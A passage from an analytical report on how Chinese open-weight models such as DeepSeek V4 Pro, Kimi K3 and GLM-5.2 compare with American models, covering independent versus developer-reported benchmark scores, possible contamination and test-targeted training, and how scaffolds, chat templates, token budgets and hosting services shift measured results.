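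CAISI would need a private set of SWE-bench-style repairs to separate memorisation from skill. If V4 Pro scored far below 74% on new repairs of similar difficulty while GPT-5.5 stayed near 81%, memorisation would be the better explanation. Until someone runs that test, PortBench is a better guide to how V4 Pro handles a large, unfamiliar programming job than SWE-bench Verified, which is more informative about small repairs to well-known Python projects.

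### What V4 Pro costs to run

In its September 2025 study, CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-5 mini. Despite its low prices per token, DeepSeek's model cost more per finished task. In *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, Ticong (2025) attributes the difference partly to the extra passes DeepSeek's model needed.

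By contrast, CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more across the benchmarks.

The prices that CAISI used show why the type of work makes such a difference.

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Cached input (already processed) | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

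V4 Pro costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input, which makes up most of what an agent reads. If the hypothetical 100-step agent paid the cached price for everything it reread, its session would cost about $0.67 with V4 Pro and $1.27 with GPT-5.4 mini. For a job that involved reading 100,000 tokens once and writing a 5,000-token answer, V4 Pro would cost about twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini. These estimates assume that both models use the same number of tokens, which real models rarely do.

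CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. This is a reasonable way to find the strongest American competitor on price, but it means CAISI compared V4 Pro with a single model. Its finding doesn't show how much a user would save, or lose in quality, by choosing V4 Pro over GPT-5.5.

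The filter also relied on price per token, even though CAISI's own 2025 study had shown that this can be misleading. A model with expensive tokens might use so few to finish a job that it costs less overall, and the filter would have removed it before CAISI could find out.

The cost comparison is least informative about long software jobs. CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved, so the comparison omits money spent on failed attempts. CAISI also left out PortBench because its own method for comparing costs can't yet handle continuous scores. SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the two software tests left, and a company would learn little from it about the cost of having V4 Pro rewrite whole programs.

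### Kimi K3

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and published their results on 23 July 2026, four days before Moonshot released the weights. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a small selection of cyber tests because of how K3 was hosted. K3 therefore got no score on SWE-bench Verified or PortBench.

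The most relevant test for autonomy was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models did so in six or seven out of ten. K3 can therefore sometimes sustain very long work unaided, though the network had no active defenders.

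UK AISI planned to test K3 again on the same basis as V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 once the weights were available. Those tests also measure hacking, so they wouldn't show whether K3 had closed the gap on PortBench.

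## Developers' own scores compared with independent ones

Moonshot reported that Kimi K2 Thinking solved 71.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but CAISI measured 56.2%. Developers often publish higher scores than outside evaluators get. These gaps are weak evidence of exaggeration, because CAISI also gets lower scores than OpenAI and Anthropic published for their own models. The choice of benchmarks probably matters more, since a developer can make a model look months more advanced by publishing accurate scores only from tests that suit it.

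### The reporting gap on SWE-bench Verified

The reporting gap is the developer's score for a model minus an independent evaluator's score for that model on the same benchmark. For K2 Thinking, the gap is 71.3 − 56.2, or 15.1 percentage points.

CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to run low, so something particular to Kimi could explain only the part of the gap that American models don't share. OpenAI announced 74.9% for GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic announced 72.5% for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. For the 2026 models, the research company SemiAnalysis lists DeepSeek's own figure of 80.6% for V4 Pro, and Codersera's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Review* (2026) gives 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

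| Model | Developer's score | CAISI's score | Reporting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% | 25.4% | 23.8 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 56.2% | 15.1 points |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 63.0% | 11.9 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.6% | 73.6% | 7.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% | 66.7% | 5.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 79% | About 2 points |

The gaps for GPT-5 and Opus 4 average about 9 points, about 6 less than K2 Thinking's. This is weak evidence that K2 Thinking's gap is unusually large, because the two American models' gaps also differ from each other by 6 points. K2 Thinking's gap is only 3 points larger than GPT-5's, which could easily be chance.

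The gap between the developer's score and the independent one is about 5 points larger for V4 Pro than for Opus 4.6. This difference could be due to chance, since CAISI's score for V4 Pro has a standard error of 2.8 points. Chinese models also don't always have larger gaps than American ones, as GPT-5's gap is larger than V4 Pro's.

R1 has by far the largest gap between DeepSeek's score and CAISI's, most likely because the two tested it differently. DeepSeek used Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure, while CAISI ran R1 as an agent, a role in which it performed poorly.

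Moonshot's set-up also differed from CAISI's. According to Moonshot AI's *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the company used its own scaffold, adapted from a software repair agent called SWE-agent. It limited how much text the command-line and editing tools could return to the model, and rewrote the instructions to suit the tasks. CAISI gave every model the same plain agent, without this tailoring. Moonshot also averaged five runs, so a single lucky run can't explain the 71.3%.

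The token budget may also have mattered. Moonshot says K2 Thinking can make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row, but an agent that reads and writes 1,000 tokens at each step would exhaust CAISI's current SWE-bench budget after about 130 calls.

A coincidence in V4 Pro's scores also points to the budget. A copy of DeepSeek's results hosted by NVIDIA gives V4 Pro 73.6% with thinking turned off and 80.6% at the maximum setting. CAISI used the maximum setting and got 73.6%, the same as DeepSeek's score without thinking. The extra thinking may have used up tokens that the agent needed for the repair, though nobody has tested this.

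### Why memorisation doesn't explain the reporting gap

If V4 Pro had memorised the repairs during training, it would have scored higher in both DeepSeek's tests and CAISI's, because both used the same weights, and the gap between the scores would be roughly unchanged. The same is true of training on similar tasks, unless the model learned to do them only in DeepSeek's scaffold.

Scores may differ when an agent can look up answers during the test, because one evaluator may allow web access that another blocks. Moonshot AI tested this with K2 Thinking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The model scored 51.3% when it could open Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, and 44.9% when it couldn't. Moonshot published the lower figure as its main result. If it had published the higher one, an outside evaluator that blocked the site would have found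 a gap of more than 6 points.

CAISI has largely ruled out another possible cause, faulty hosting, for two models. It reproduced DeepSeek's score for V4 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, and later Zhipu's scores for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics test. A model answers these questions in a single reply, with no agent involved. Since the scores agreed under those conditions, the scaffold and the budget are the most likely causes of V4 Pro's gap on SWE-bench.

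Settings also affect scores on single-reply tests. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks without a prompt from Zhipu that told the model how to lay out its answer. CAISI used the prompt, but an evaluator who didn't know about it would have recorded the lower scores.

### The choice of benchmarks

Two evaluators can give different impressions of a model without disagreeing on any score, because they test different things. According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's own suite, V4 Pro performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

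CAISI says it fixed its suite in advance, which protects against dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well. But its full results show how much the scores still depend on which abilities the suite covers.

| Benchmark | Subject | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (private) | Translating programs | 44% | 60% | −16 |
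| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |

CAISI and DeepSeek hardly disagree about science and mathematics, where V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 or scores slightly higher. They disagree mainly because of the tests in the top three rows, which DeepSeek's report does not include. The hacking score is also less certain than the others because CAISI ran only part of that test and estimated the rest.

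The newsletter Interconnects objects that tests such as PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 have a huge effect on CAISI's overall score. They do, because CAISI weights its five subject areas equally. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counts as much as all three mathematics tests together. Interconnects also objects to CAISI's plain agent and fixed token budget, since developers train their models in richer scaffolds such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

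For autonomy, however, PortBench and the hacking puzzles are more relevant than the tests in the lower half of the table. They require a long series of actions on a computer, while the science and mathematics tests require only an answer. CAISI's suite may make V4 Pro look weaker overall than it is, but DeepSeek's selection left out tests of unaided computer work on which V4 Pro did poorly.

DeepSeek's description of V4 Pro is more modest than its benchmark chart. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimates that the model trails the best models in reasoning by "approximately 3 to 6 months". It rates V4 Pro slightly below the best closed models on public agentic benchmarks. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agentic work, V4 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

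The "two months" was therefore CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores. DeepSeek itself estimated a gap of three to six months, in reasoning only, while CAISI estimated eight. Chris McGuire, in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), quotes DeepSeek's estimate as if it covered the whole model, but he has a good case for a similar gap in agentic work, because DeepSeek had compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5.

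Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, on what it called standard coding benchmarks. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found it well behind even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

### Public and private tests

Håvard Tveit Ihle, a researcher at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, looked for the same pattern across many more tests. His May 2026 analysis, *How far behind are open models*, compares open-weight with closed models on 17 benchmarks. It classes some of these benchmarks as "private", including a few whose questions some outsiders have seen.

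| Type | Benchmarks | Delay of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Private (8) | FrontierMath, FrontierMath Tier 4, WeirdML, SimpleBench, METR's time horizons, FictionLiveBench, ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | 8–10 months |
| Public (9) | GPQA Diamond, MATH Level 5, OTIS Mock AIME, GSM8K, MMLU, MMLU-Pro, Aider Polyglot, Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam | 4–6 months |

The method sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart. For each threshold, it measures the delay between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them in January 2025, a delay of 4.3 months. The analysis assigns each delay to the open-weight model's release date and fits a smooth curve through about 110 data points.

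If an evaluator hadn't tested an important model, the measured interval might start or end too late. Ihle had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which data points to reject for this reason. People overruled it in some cases, always to include a point it had rejected. Restricting the analysis to Chinese open-weight models gives basically the same results from mid-2024 on.

The delay on private tests is almost twice as long as on public ones, but weaker reasoning could also explain this, because all three benchmarks that Ihle classes as reasoning tests are private. The groups also contain few agentic tests, and METR's time horizons, the most relevant of the private ones, include no Chinese model after K2 Thinking.

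Hosting faults could also exaggerate the private delay, because people who run private tests often rely on outside hosting companies. OpenAI has also had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed models have had some exposure to the ARC puzzles. Both would raise closed models' scores, so the delay would be counted from too early a date and look longer.

Many of the older public scores on GSM8K and MMLU come from the developers themselves. Ihle suspects that the delay in real work is even longer than on private tests, because developers also train on the kinds of tasks that are easy to turn into benchmarks. He presents this as speculation, and his data can't show whether he is right.

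### Four possible explanations

Chinese developers may train their models towards well-known tests, which they can do without cheating. Interconnects describes a market in which leading American companies pay enormous sums for new training exercises, and followers, often Chinese, later buy the same exercises at a steep discount. A company that trains on these older exercises will be strongest at kinds of tasks that have been popular for a while. Ihle told Hindustan Times that Chinese labs appear, perhaps unwittingly, to "teach to the test".

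The models may also have seen the test questions themselves, the evaluators may be using unsuitable scaffolds and budgets, or the models may be better at some subjects than others. Each explanation implies different results.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Training towards known tests | The model does well on new questions of a familiar kind but badly on unfamiliar tasks that American models find equally hard |
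| Contamination | The model's score falls when someone replaces the questions with new ones of the same kind and difficulty |
| Scaffold and budget | The model's score rises when someone changes only the scaffold or the budget |
| Uneven skill | The model trails in the same subjects whether the questions are public or private |

The owner of a private benchmark could test the effect of publication directly by publishing a random half of the tasks, keeping the other half secret and waiting for the next generation of models. If Chinese models improved more on the published half than American models did, publication would be helping them more. Both halves would have the same subjects and difficulty, and the evaluator could use the same scaffold for both, so neither uneven ability across subjects nor differences in scaffolds could explain the result. However, the experiment would permanently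 spoil half the benchmark, which may be why evaluators are reluctant to run it.

Differences in scaffolds and budgets best explain the gap between developers' scores and independent ones. They don't easily explain why V4 Pro did so much worse on PortBench than on SWE-bench, because CAISI used the same agent for both, although PortBench's token limit may have contributed.

V4 Pro's results on CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles, suggest that its skills are uneven. CAISI describes the benchmark as public, but V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 on it by almost as much as on PortBench. If V4 Pro's performance depended mainly on whether a benchmark was public, it should have done better on the puzzles. But perhaps DeepSeek never trained on them because few people used the benchmark, so training towards popular tests could also produce this pattern.

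The evidence from GLM-5.2 is mixed. It was about seven months behind on WeirdML, a private set of unusual machine learning tasks, and a year behind on SimpleBench, which uses trick questions to test common sense. But it beat GPT-5.5 on an exam about office work that the research firm Artificial Analysis released on 19 June 2026, six days after Zhipu announced the model, so Zhipu couldn't have trained on that exam. This result counts against contamination as a general explanation, though Zhipu could still have trained the model on similar office tasks.

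Contamination has the weakest direct support of the four explanations, because METR found no sign of it in DeepSeek-V3, and V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini scored similarly on both SWE-bench and PortBench.

### The launch of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with results on 35 benchmarks. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier* (2026), K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) states that K3 still trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

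Moonshot's score for K3 nearly matched the independent one on DeepSWE, Datacurve's benchmark of large programming jobs and the best available check. K3 scored 67.5% in Moonshot's own scaffold and 67.3% on the official leaderboard, which uses a different scaffold. On APEX-Agents, another agentic benchmark, Moonshot listed 37.6% at launch, and the leaderboard later showed 41.0%. These results make it hard to claim that Moonshot routinely inflates its scores. They don't prove that its reporting has changed, because K2 Thinking's 15-point gap was on a different benchmark.

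The scores of the American models in Moonshot's table need more caution. Anthropic's Fable 5 has safety filters that hand some requests to a weaker model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card discloses that this happened on 35% of the tasks in SWE-Marathon, a test of very long software jobs. K3 beat Fable 5 on that test by 42% to 35%, and it is unclear which would have won without the filters. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Moonshot listed Fable 5 at 84.6% at launch and 88.0% in the model card. K3's score stayed at 88.3%, so its lead shrank from 3.7 points to 0.3.

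CAISI's capability tests, by contrast, use versions of the American models without their system-level filters, as in its comparison of GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's figures for American models are closer to what a paying customer gets, while CAISI's are closer to what the models can do. American models will therefore compare better with Chinese ones in CAISI's tables than in Moonshot's, even if every evaluator runs the Chinese model perfectly.

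The selection of benchmarks also favoured K3. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 test vision or agentic work, and none tests cybersecurity, long documents or serious mathematics. Outside evaluators soon found weaknesses in two of these areas. Epoch AI's preliminary results put K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath. In the simulated network attack run by UK AISI and CAISI, K3 got further than GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

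K3 did much better on private tests of office work. Gradient's *Open vs closed model gap revisited* reports that it came third on the Vals Index, behind Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Vals AI builds this index from private tests in finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding, and runs every model in the same scaffold on each test. K3 would probably have ranked lower if its ability depended on public questions or on Moonshot's own scaffold.

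Uneven skill explains K3's results more easily than V4 Pro's. K3 is close to the frontier in programming and office work but further behind in mathematics and long cyberattacks. Its performance also varies within office work. In the tax section of Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of long professional tasks, K3 scored 13.4%, compared with 17.1% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Sol and 6.9% for V4 Pro.

Effort settings and token use complicate the comparison. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, notes that all of K3's scores come from its maximum effort setting, and that the model typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on similar tests. He expects K3 to do less well in practice than on benchmarks. He wrote this when few people had been able to try the model, and said he was less certain than usual.

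### Results since August 2026

DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on DeepSWE rose from 12.8% for the April preview to 62.7% for the general release in August, according to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*, a copy of DeepSeek's model card. Datacurve had measured 8% for the preview. Over the same period, V4 Pro's score rose by 16 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 5 points on Humanity's Last Exam without tools.

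A gain of 50 points in under four months looks like the result of deliberate work on this kind of task. DeepSeek may have taught the model to handle large programming jobs in general, or only the sort in DeepSWE. PortBench could help show which, because its tasks are private and also involve a lot of new code. If the August version scored around 60% on PortBench instead of 44%, the improvement would reflect more than practice for one benchmark.

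FlowHunt, a software company that publishes a leaderboard, lists an outside DeepSWE score of 62.8% for V4 Pro, almost identical to DeepSeek's own. It lists 14.1% for V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of professional command-line work, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.6%. The list may mix model versions or set-ups, because it also gives V4 Pro 96.4% on SWE-bench Verified, about 16 points more than DeepSeek claimed for the preview. The contrast between the DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench scores would be strong evidence of narrow training if both came from the August model.

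Moonshot's newest model did far better on the same benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. Artificial Analysis tests the models independently, so the result doesn't depend on Moonshot's own reporting. However, the lead is small. Open-source contributors also helped develop the benchmark, so a high score doesn't rule out training towards similar tasks. A private test such as PortBench would be a better check.

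## How scaffold, tool format and hosting change the result

Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0 with 67.2%, but Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page ranks it third on the same benchmark with 60.9%, behind two Anthropic models. The difference probably comes from the software between the model and the tasks. Self-reporting can't explain it, because neither figure comes from Moonshot.

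The scaffold converts the session record into text for the model, finds the commands in the model's replies, decides how much of the past to keep and ends the run when it reaches a limit. A bug or poor choice in any of these steps can lower the score of a model that could have done the task. The largest measured effects exceed 20 percentage points, more than any gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's tests.

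### METR's set-up for DeepSeek-R1

Most current models support function calling. The developer trains the model to request a tool in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and inputs, and the server passes this request to the scaffold separately from the rest of the reply. R1 did not support this when METR tested it, so METR told it to put its commands between code fences, the rows of backticks that mark code in ordinary text. The scaffold then ran the first fenced block in each reply.

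R1's reasoning made its commands harder to find. The model puts its reasoning between an opening and a closing marker, then gives its answer. Sometimes it wrote several closing markers, so METR couldn't tell where the answer began and ignored those replies while adjusting the scaffold. At other times, R1 wrote a command in the middle of its reasoning and ended the reply there.

In the Triframe scaffold, R1 wrote a plan and then rated six candidate commands. This gave it some protection against its own mistakes, because a bad command could get a low rating before it was run. The approach suits a model that recovers poorly from errors, but it uses a lot of text. For example, if R1 reasoned for 1,000 tokens before the plan and before each candidate, it would write 7,000 tokens of reasoning for each command it ran, not counting the ratings.

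METR removed this reasoning from the history it gave R1 at later steps, but kept R1's earlier commands and their results. METR found that these changes improved R1's performance on the development tasks, though it doesn't say by how much. DeepSeek recommends a temperature (the degree of randomness in a model's choice of words) between 0.5 and 0.7. METR used 1.0 and found no significant difference between that and 0.6.

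For RE-Bench, METR switched from the Triframe scaffold to AIDE because AIDE did better in the first runs. R1 did the main work, and DeepSeek-V3 did the easier job of commenting on the results because R1 was too slow to use for both. RE-Bench limits an agent's time, so a slow server would have lowered R1's score. METR found that Fireworks' speed varied but was comparable to that of DeepSeek's own service.

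METR first ran V3 in Modular, a basic scaffold that worked well for most frontier models, and then found that Triframe improved its performance significantly. If METR had used Modular for every model, V3's measured time horizon would have been shorter, and many readers would have attributed that to the model rather than the scaffold. The final result may still be too low, because METR didn't use V3's function calling. It was running V3 on another company's servers, and DeepSeek hadn't specified how its own servers handle function calling. METR thought DeepSeek's version might help V3 write its commands.

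### Chat templates and tool calls

Newer Chinese models support function calling, but the server has to implement it correctly. A model receives a conversation as one string of text. A chat template, which the developer supplies with the weights, joins the messages into that string and marks who is speaking and where a tool call begins. The developer trained the model on strings in exactly this format, so small departures from it can make the model's output worse.

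vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an especially bad case. vLLM is open-source software that many companies use to run open-weight models. One of its contributors ran the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 on it and sent it about 4,000 test requests. On Moonshot's own service, these requests produced 1,286 valid tool calls. On vLLM they produced 218.

The contributor found three faults:

- The template can add a marker that opens the model's turn, but vLLM dropped the option that requests it. Without the marker, the model often continued the conversation as plain text instead of replying.
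- If an earlier message contained a tool call but no text, vLLM replaced the empty text with a small data structure. The template then printed the code for that structure into the conversation.
- Each tool call has an identifier. When the history contained identifiers in another system's style, the model sometimes copied that style, and vLLM crashed on the unfamiliar identifier and threw away a valid call.

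After the Kimi team corrected the template, valid calls rose to 1,007, according to the results table (the text says 971). There were still 318 invalid calls. The contributor examined these and found the model calling tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. This rarely affects Moonshot's customers because its service restricts the model's output so that it can call only the tools offered.

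Moonshot's perfect record on this test is therefore partly due to its server software. A test on Moonshot's service shows what its customers get, while a test on plain vLLM shows what people get if they download the weights and do little else. A determined user of the weights could build the missing restriction, so Moonshot's service is probably the better guide to what people could eventually do with the weights.

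Moonshot now publishes a test for other companies that host its models. The test replays a fixed set of requests and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's service, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, a version of the test for a general evaluation tool. It measures whether the model calls a tool in the same situations and whether its calls are valid.

In Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from 15 November 2025, all of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls were valid on Moonshot's service and on Fireworks. The share was 95.5% on SGLang and about 87% on vLLM, which are both programs for running models. But the model made 13% fewer calls on Fireworks (1,703) than on Moonshot's service (1,958). Moonshot AI allows for some difference of this kind because the model's output is partly random.

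Moonshot has a commercial interest in these results because it sells access to its own service. But anyone can rerun the test, and a vLLM contributor reached a similar conclusion about vLLM.

A few invalid tool calls matter more for an agent than for a chatbot. The September version of K2 made 1,271 calls on the hosting service Chutes, and 42 were invalid. At that rate, an agent that makes 150 calls would run into about five errors. A good agent reads the error message and tries again, which uses some extra tokens, but one that recovers as badly as R1 did could fail the whole task.

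### What the model remembers

Discarding past reasoning, as METR did with R1, would be a mistake with Moonshot's newer models. SemiAnalysis notes that Kimi K3 requires the scaffold to pass back its earlier thinking when it uses tools. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that the company's service now checks for this in thinking mode and enforces the recommended temperature. Moonshot introduced these checks after users reported odd benchmark scores for K2 Thinking, many of which came from wrong settings.

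DeepSeek and Moonshot probably give opposite advice because they trained their models differently. DeepSeek trained R1 to think once and answer, so its old reasoning was mostly clutter. Moonshot trained K2 Thinking to think between tool calls, so its action at step 40 may depend on a plan it made at step 5. An evaluator who copied a scaffold from one model to the other could easily reduce the second model's performance without seeing an error message.

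Keeping the reasoning also uses up the token budget faster. Suppose the hypothetical agent from the section on software scores, which writes 1,000 tokens per step and gets 1,000 back, also writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning per step. The table shows roughly how many steps it could take within CAISI's SWE-bench budget of 500,000 weighted tokens. It also shows the effect of the limits in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which are 2 million newly processed tokens and 20 million reread ones.

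| What the agent does | Steps within CAISI's budget | Steps within Epoch AI's limits |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think | 130 | 140 |
| Thinks, and the scaffold discards the thinking | 74 | 140 |
| Thinks, and the scaffold keeps the thinking | 58 | 80 |

The two budgets are almost equivalent for an agent that doesn't think, but CAISI's is much tighter for one that does. CAISI ran V4 Pro at maximum thinking and preserved its reasoning, as DeepSeek recommends. Those settings are right for the model, but they leave it fewer steps under a fixed budget. Epoch AI reports that models reach its limits only when they get stuck in a loop.

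A model also has a context window, which limits how much text it can read at once. K2 Thinking's is 256,000 tokens, and an agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step would fill it in about 130 steps. In its tests with search tools, Moonshot AI hid all earlier tool outputs once the record grew too long, though the model could still see its earlier actions. An evaluator who instead ended the run when the record grew too long would never see the sessions of 200 to 300 tool calls that Moonshot advertises.

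### Faults at the hosting company

Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports an experiment in which only the hosting company changed. Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, four times each. Every model, including K2 Thinking, scored differently from one company to another.

Some hosting companies rejected requests because too many had arrived at once. Others returned empty replies or cut them off before the limit Epoch AI had set. Amazon's service didn't receive the reasoning effort setting for gpt-oss, so the model scored equally well at all three levels. Epoch AI tried each question up to three times and counted it as wrong if all the attempts failed, so the results show how much these errors could affect a careless evaluator's scores. In its regular testing, Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before it publishes a score.

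The companies also served the new GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. Hosting faults tend to disappear in the months after a release, but evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out. This puts Chinese models at a particular disadvantage, because evaluators normally reach closed American models through the developer's own service, while METR and others avoid sending private tasks to DeepSeek or Moonshot and have to rely on another host. A faulty host often makes an open-weight model look worse and hardly ever makes it look better.

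Hosting is a clear concern for METR's 58-minute horizon for K2 Thinking, because the hosting company Novita ran the model instead of its developer, Moonshot. The evidence on Novita is mixed. Epoch AI found that Novita's limit on reply length was too low to test gpt-oss-120b properly. But when Moonshot checked the September version of K2 in the same month as METR's test, all 1,299 tool calls on Novita were valid. Neither check used K2 Thinking, so they can't show whether METR's figure is too low. METR could find out by rerunning its public tasks on Moonshot's own service, since those tasks don't need to be kept secret.

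Hosting also limited the tests of Kimi K3. TechInformed reports that UK AISI and CAISI based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark, ExploitBench, which made the estimate less certain.

### How much the scaffold matters

According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moves K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 percentage points and GPT-5's by up to 11. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes the underlying chart, in which scores range from about 55% to about 72% across three scaffolds. CAISI's 56.2% for K2 Thinking is near the bottom of that range and Moonshot's 71.3% is near the top, so a difference in scaffolds could account for the whole gap between them.

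A scaffold distorts a comparison between two models only to the extent that it helps one more than the other, so its effect on the comparison can be much smaller than its effect on either score. If K2 Thinking gained 15 points from a better scaffold and GPT-5 gained 11, the gap between them would change by only 4 points.

Scores for DeepSeek's R1-0528 vary even more. Brand and Denain (2025) report in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that it solved 33% of the tasks with Epoch AI's tools, while DeepSeek claimed 57.6% with Agentless. CAISI's figure was 44.6%. Brand and Denain found that some models often couldn't call Epoch AI's tools, and each such failure counted as a failed task. Agentless avoids this problem because it follows a fixed procedure. In February 2026 Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly, so its older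 results may understate other models' abilities too.

CAIS ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro with two scaffolds, Terminus-2, which gives a model only a command line, and Codex, which is OpenAI's own coding agent. The full-sized model scored 4 points higher with Codex, GPT-5.4 mini scored 12 points higher, and GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest, scored 15 points higher. Epoch AI also says that scaffolds matter most for weaker models, perhaps because strong models can work around a missing tool.

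In Snorkel AI's SlopCode Bench, an agent repeatedly extends its own program as the requirements change. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints, and the "core" score is the share of checkpoints at which the program passes the most important tests. Zhipu's GLM-5.1 scored twice as high in Anthropic's Claude Code as in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 did best in its own Kimi CLI and worst in Claude Code, so the best scaffold for one Chinese model can be the worst for another.

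| Model | Test | Change of scaffold | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | SWE-bench Verified | Epoch AI's tools → Agentless | 33% → 57.6% | 25 points |
| GLM-5.1 | SlopCode Bench, core | OpenCode → Claude Code | 20.4% → 40.3% | 20 points |
| GPT-5.4 nano | SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 → Codex | 37.4% → 52.1% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 → Codex | 38.3% → 50.7% | 12 points |
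| GPT-4o | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-agent → Agentless | 23% → 33.2% | 10 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | SlopCode Bench, core | Claude Code → Kimi CLI | 29.6% → 39.8% | 10 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | SWE-bench Verified | Standard → custom | 62.3% → 70.2% | 8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | SWE-bench Pro | Terminus-2 → Codex | 50.5% → 54.7% | 4 points |

The SlopCode Bench differences are unlikely to be just noise. Its leaderboard has several entries for the same OpenAI models in the same version of Codex, and core scores for the same model differ by at most 5 points. But the core score is the least strict. If a checkpoint counts only when the agent passes every test at that checkpoint and all earlier ones, K2.5 scores between 3.6% and 4.6% in all three scaffolds, a difference of two checkpoints. A better scaffold helped K2.5 get the main functions right but hardly helped it finish a long job without faults.

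The way a scaffold connects to the server can affect scores as much as the scaffold's tools do. Epoch AI cites a claim by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scores 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer service with tools, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one that most hosts offer. OpenAI claims that its newer interface adds up to 3 points on SWE-bench Verified. Both figures come from the developers, so they are weaker evidence than the independent comparisons.

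### The same scaffold for all, or the best for each

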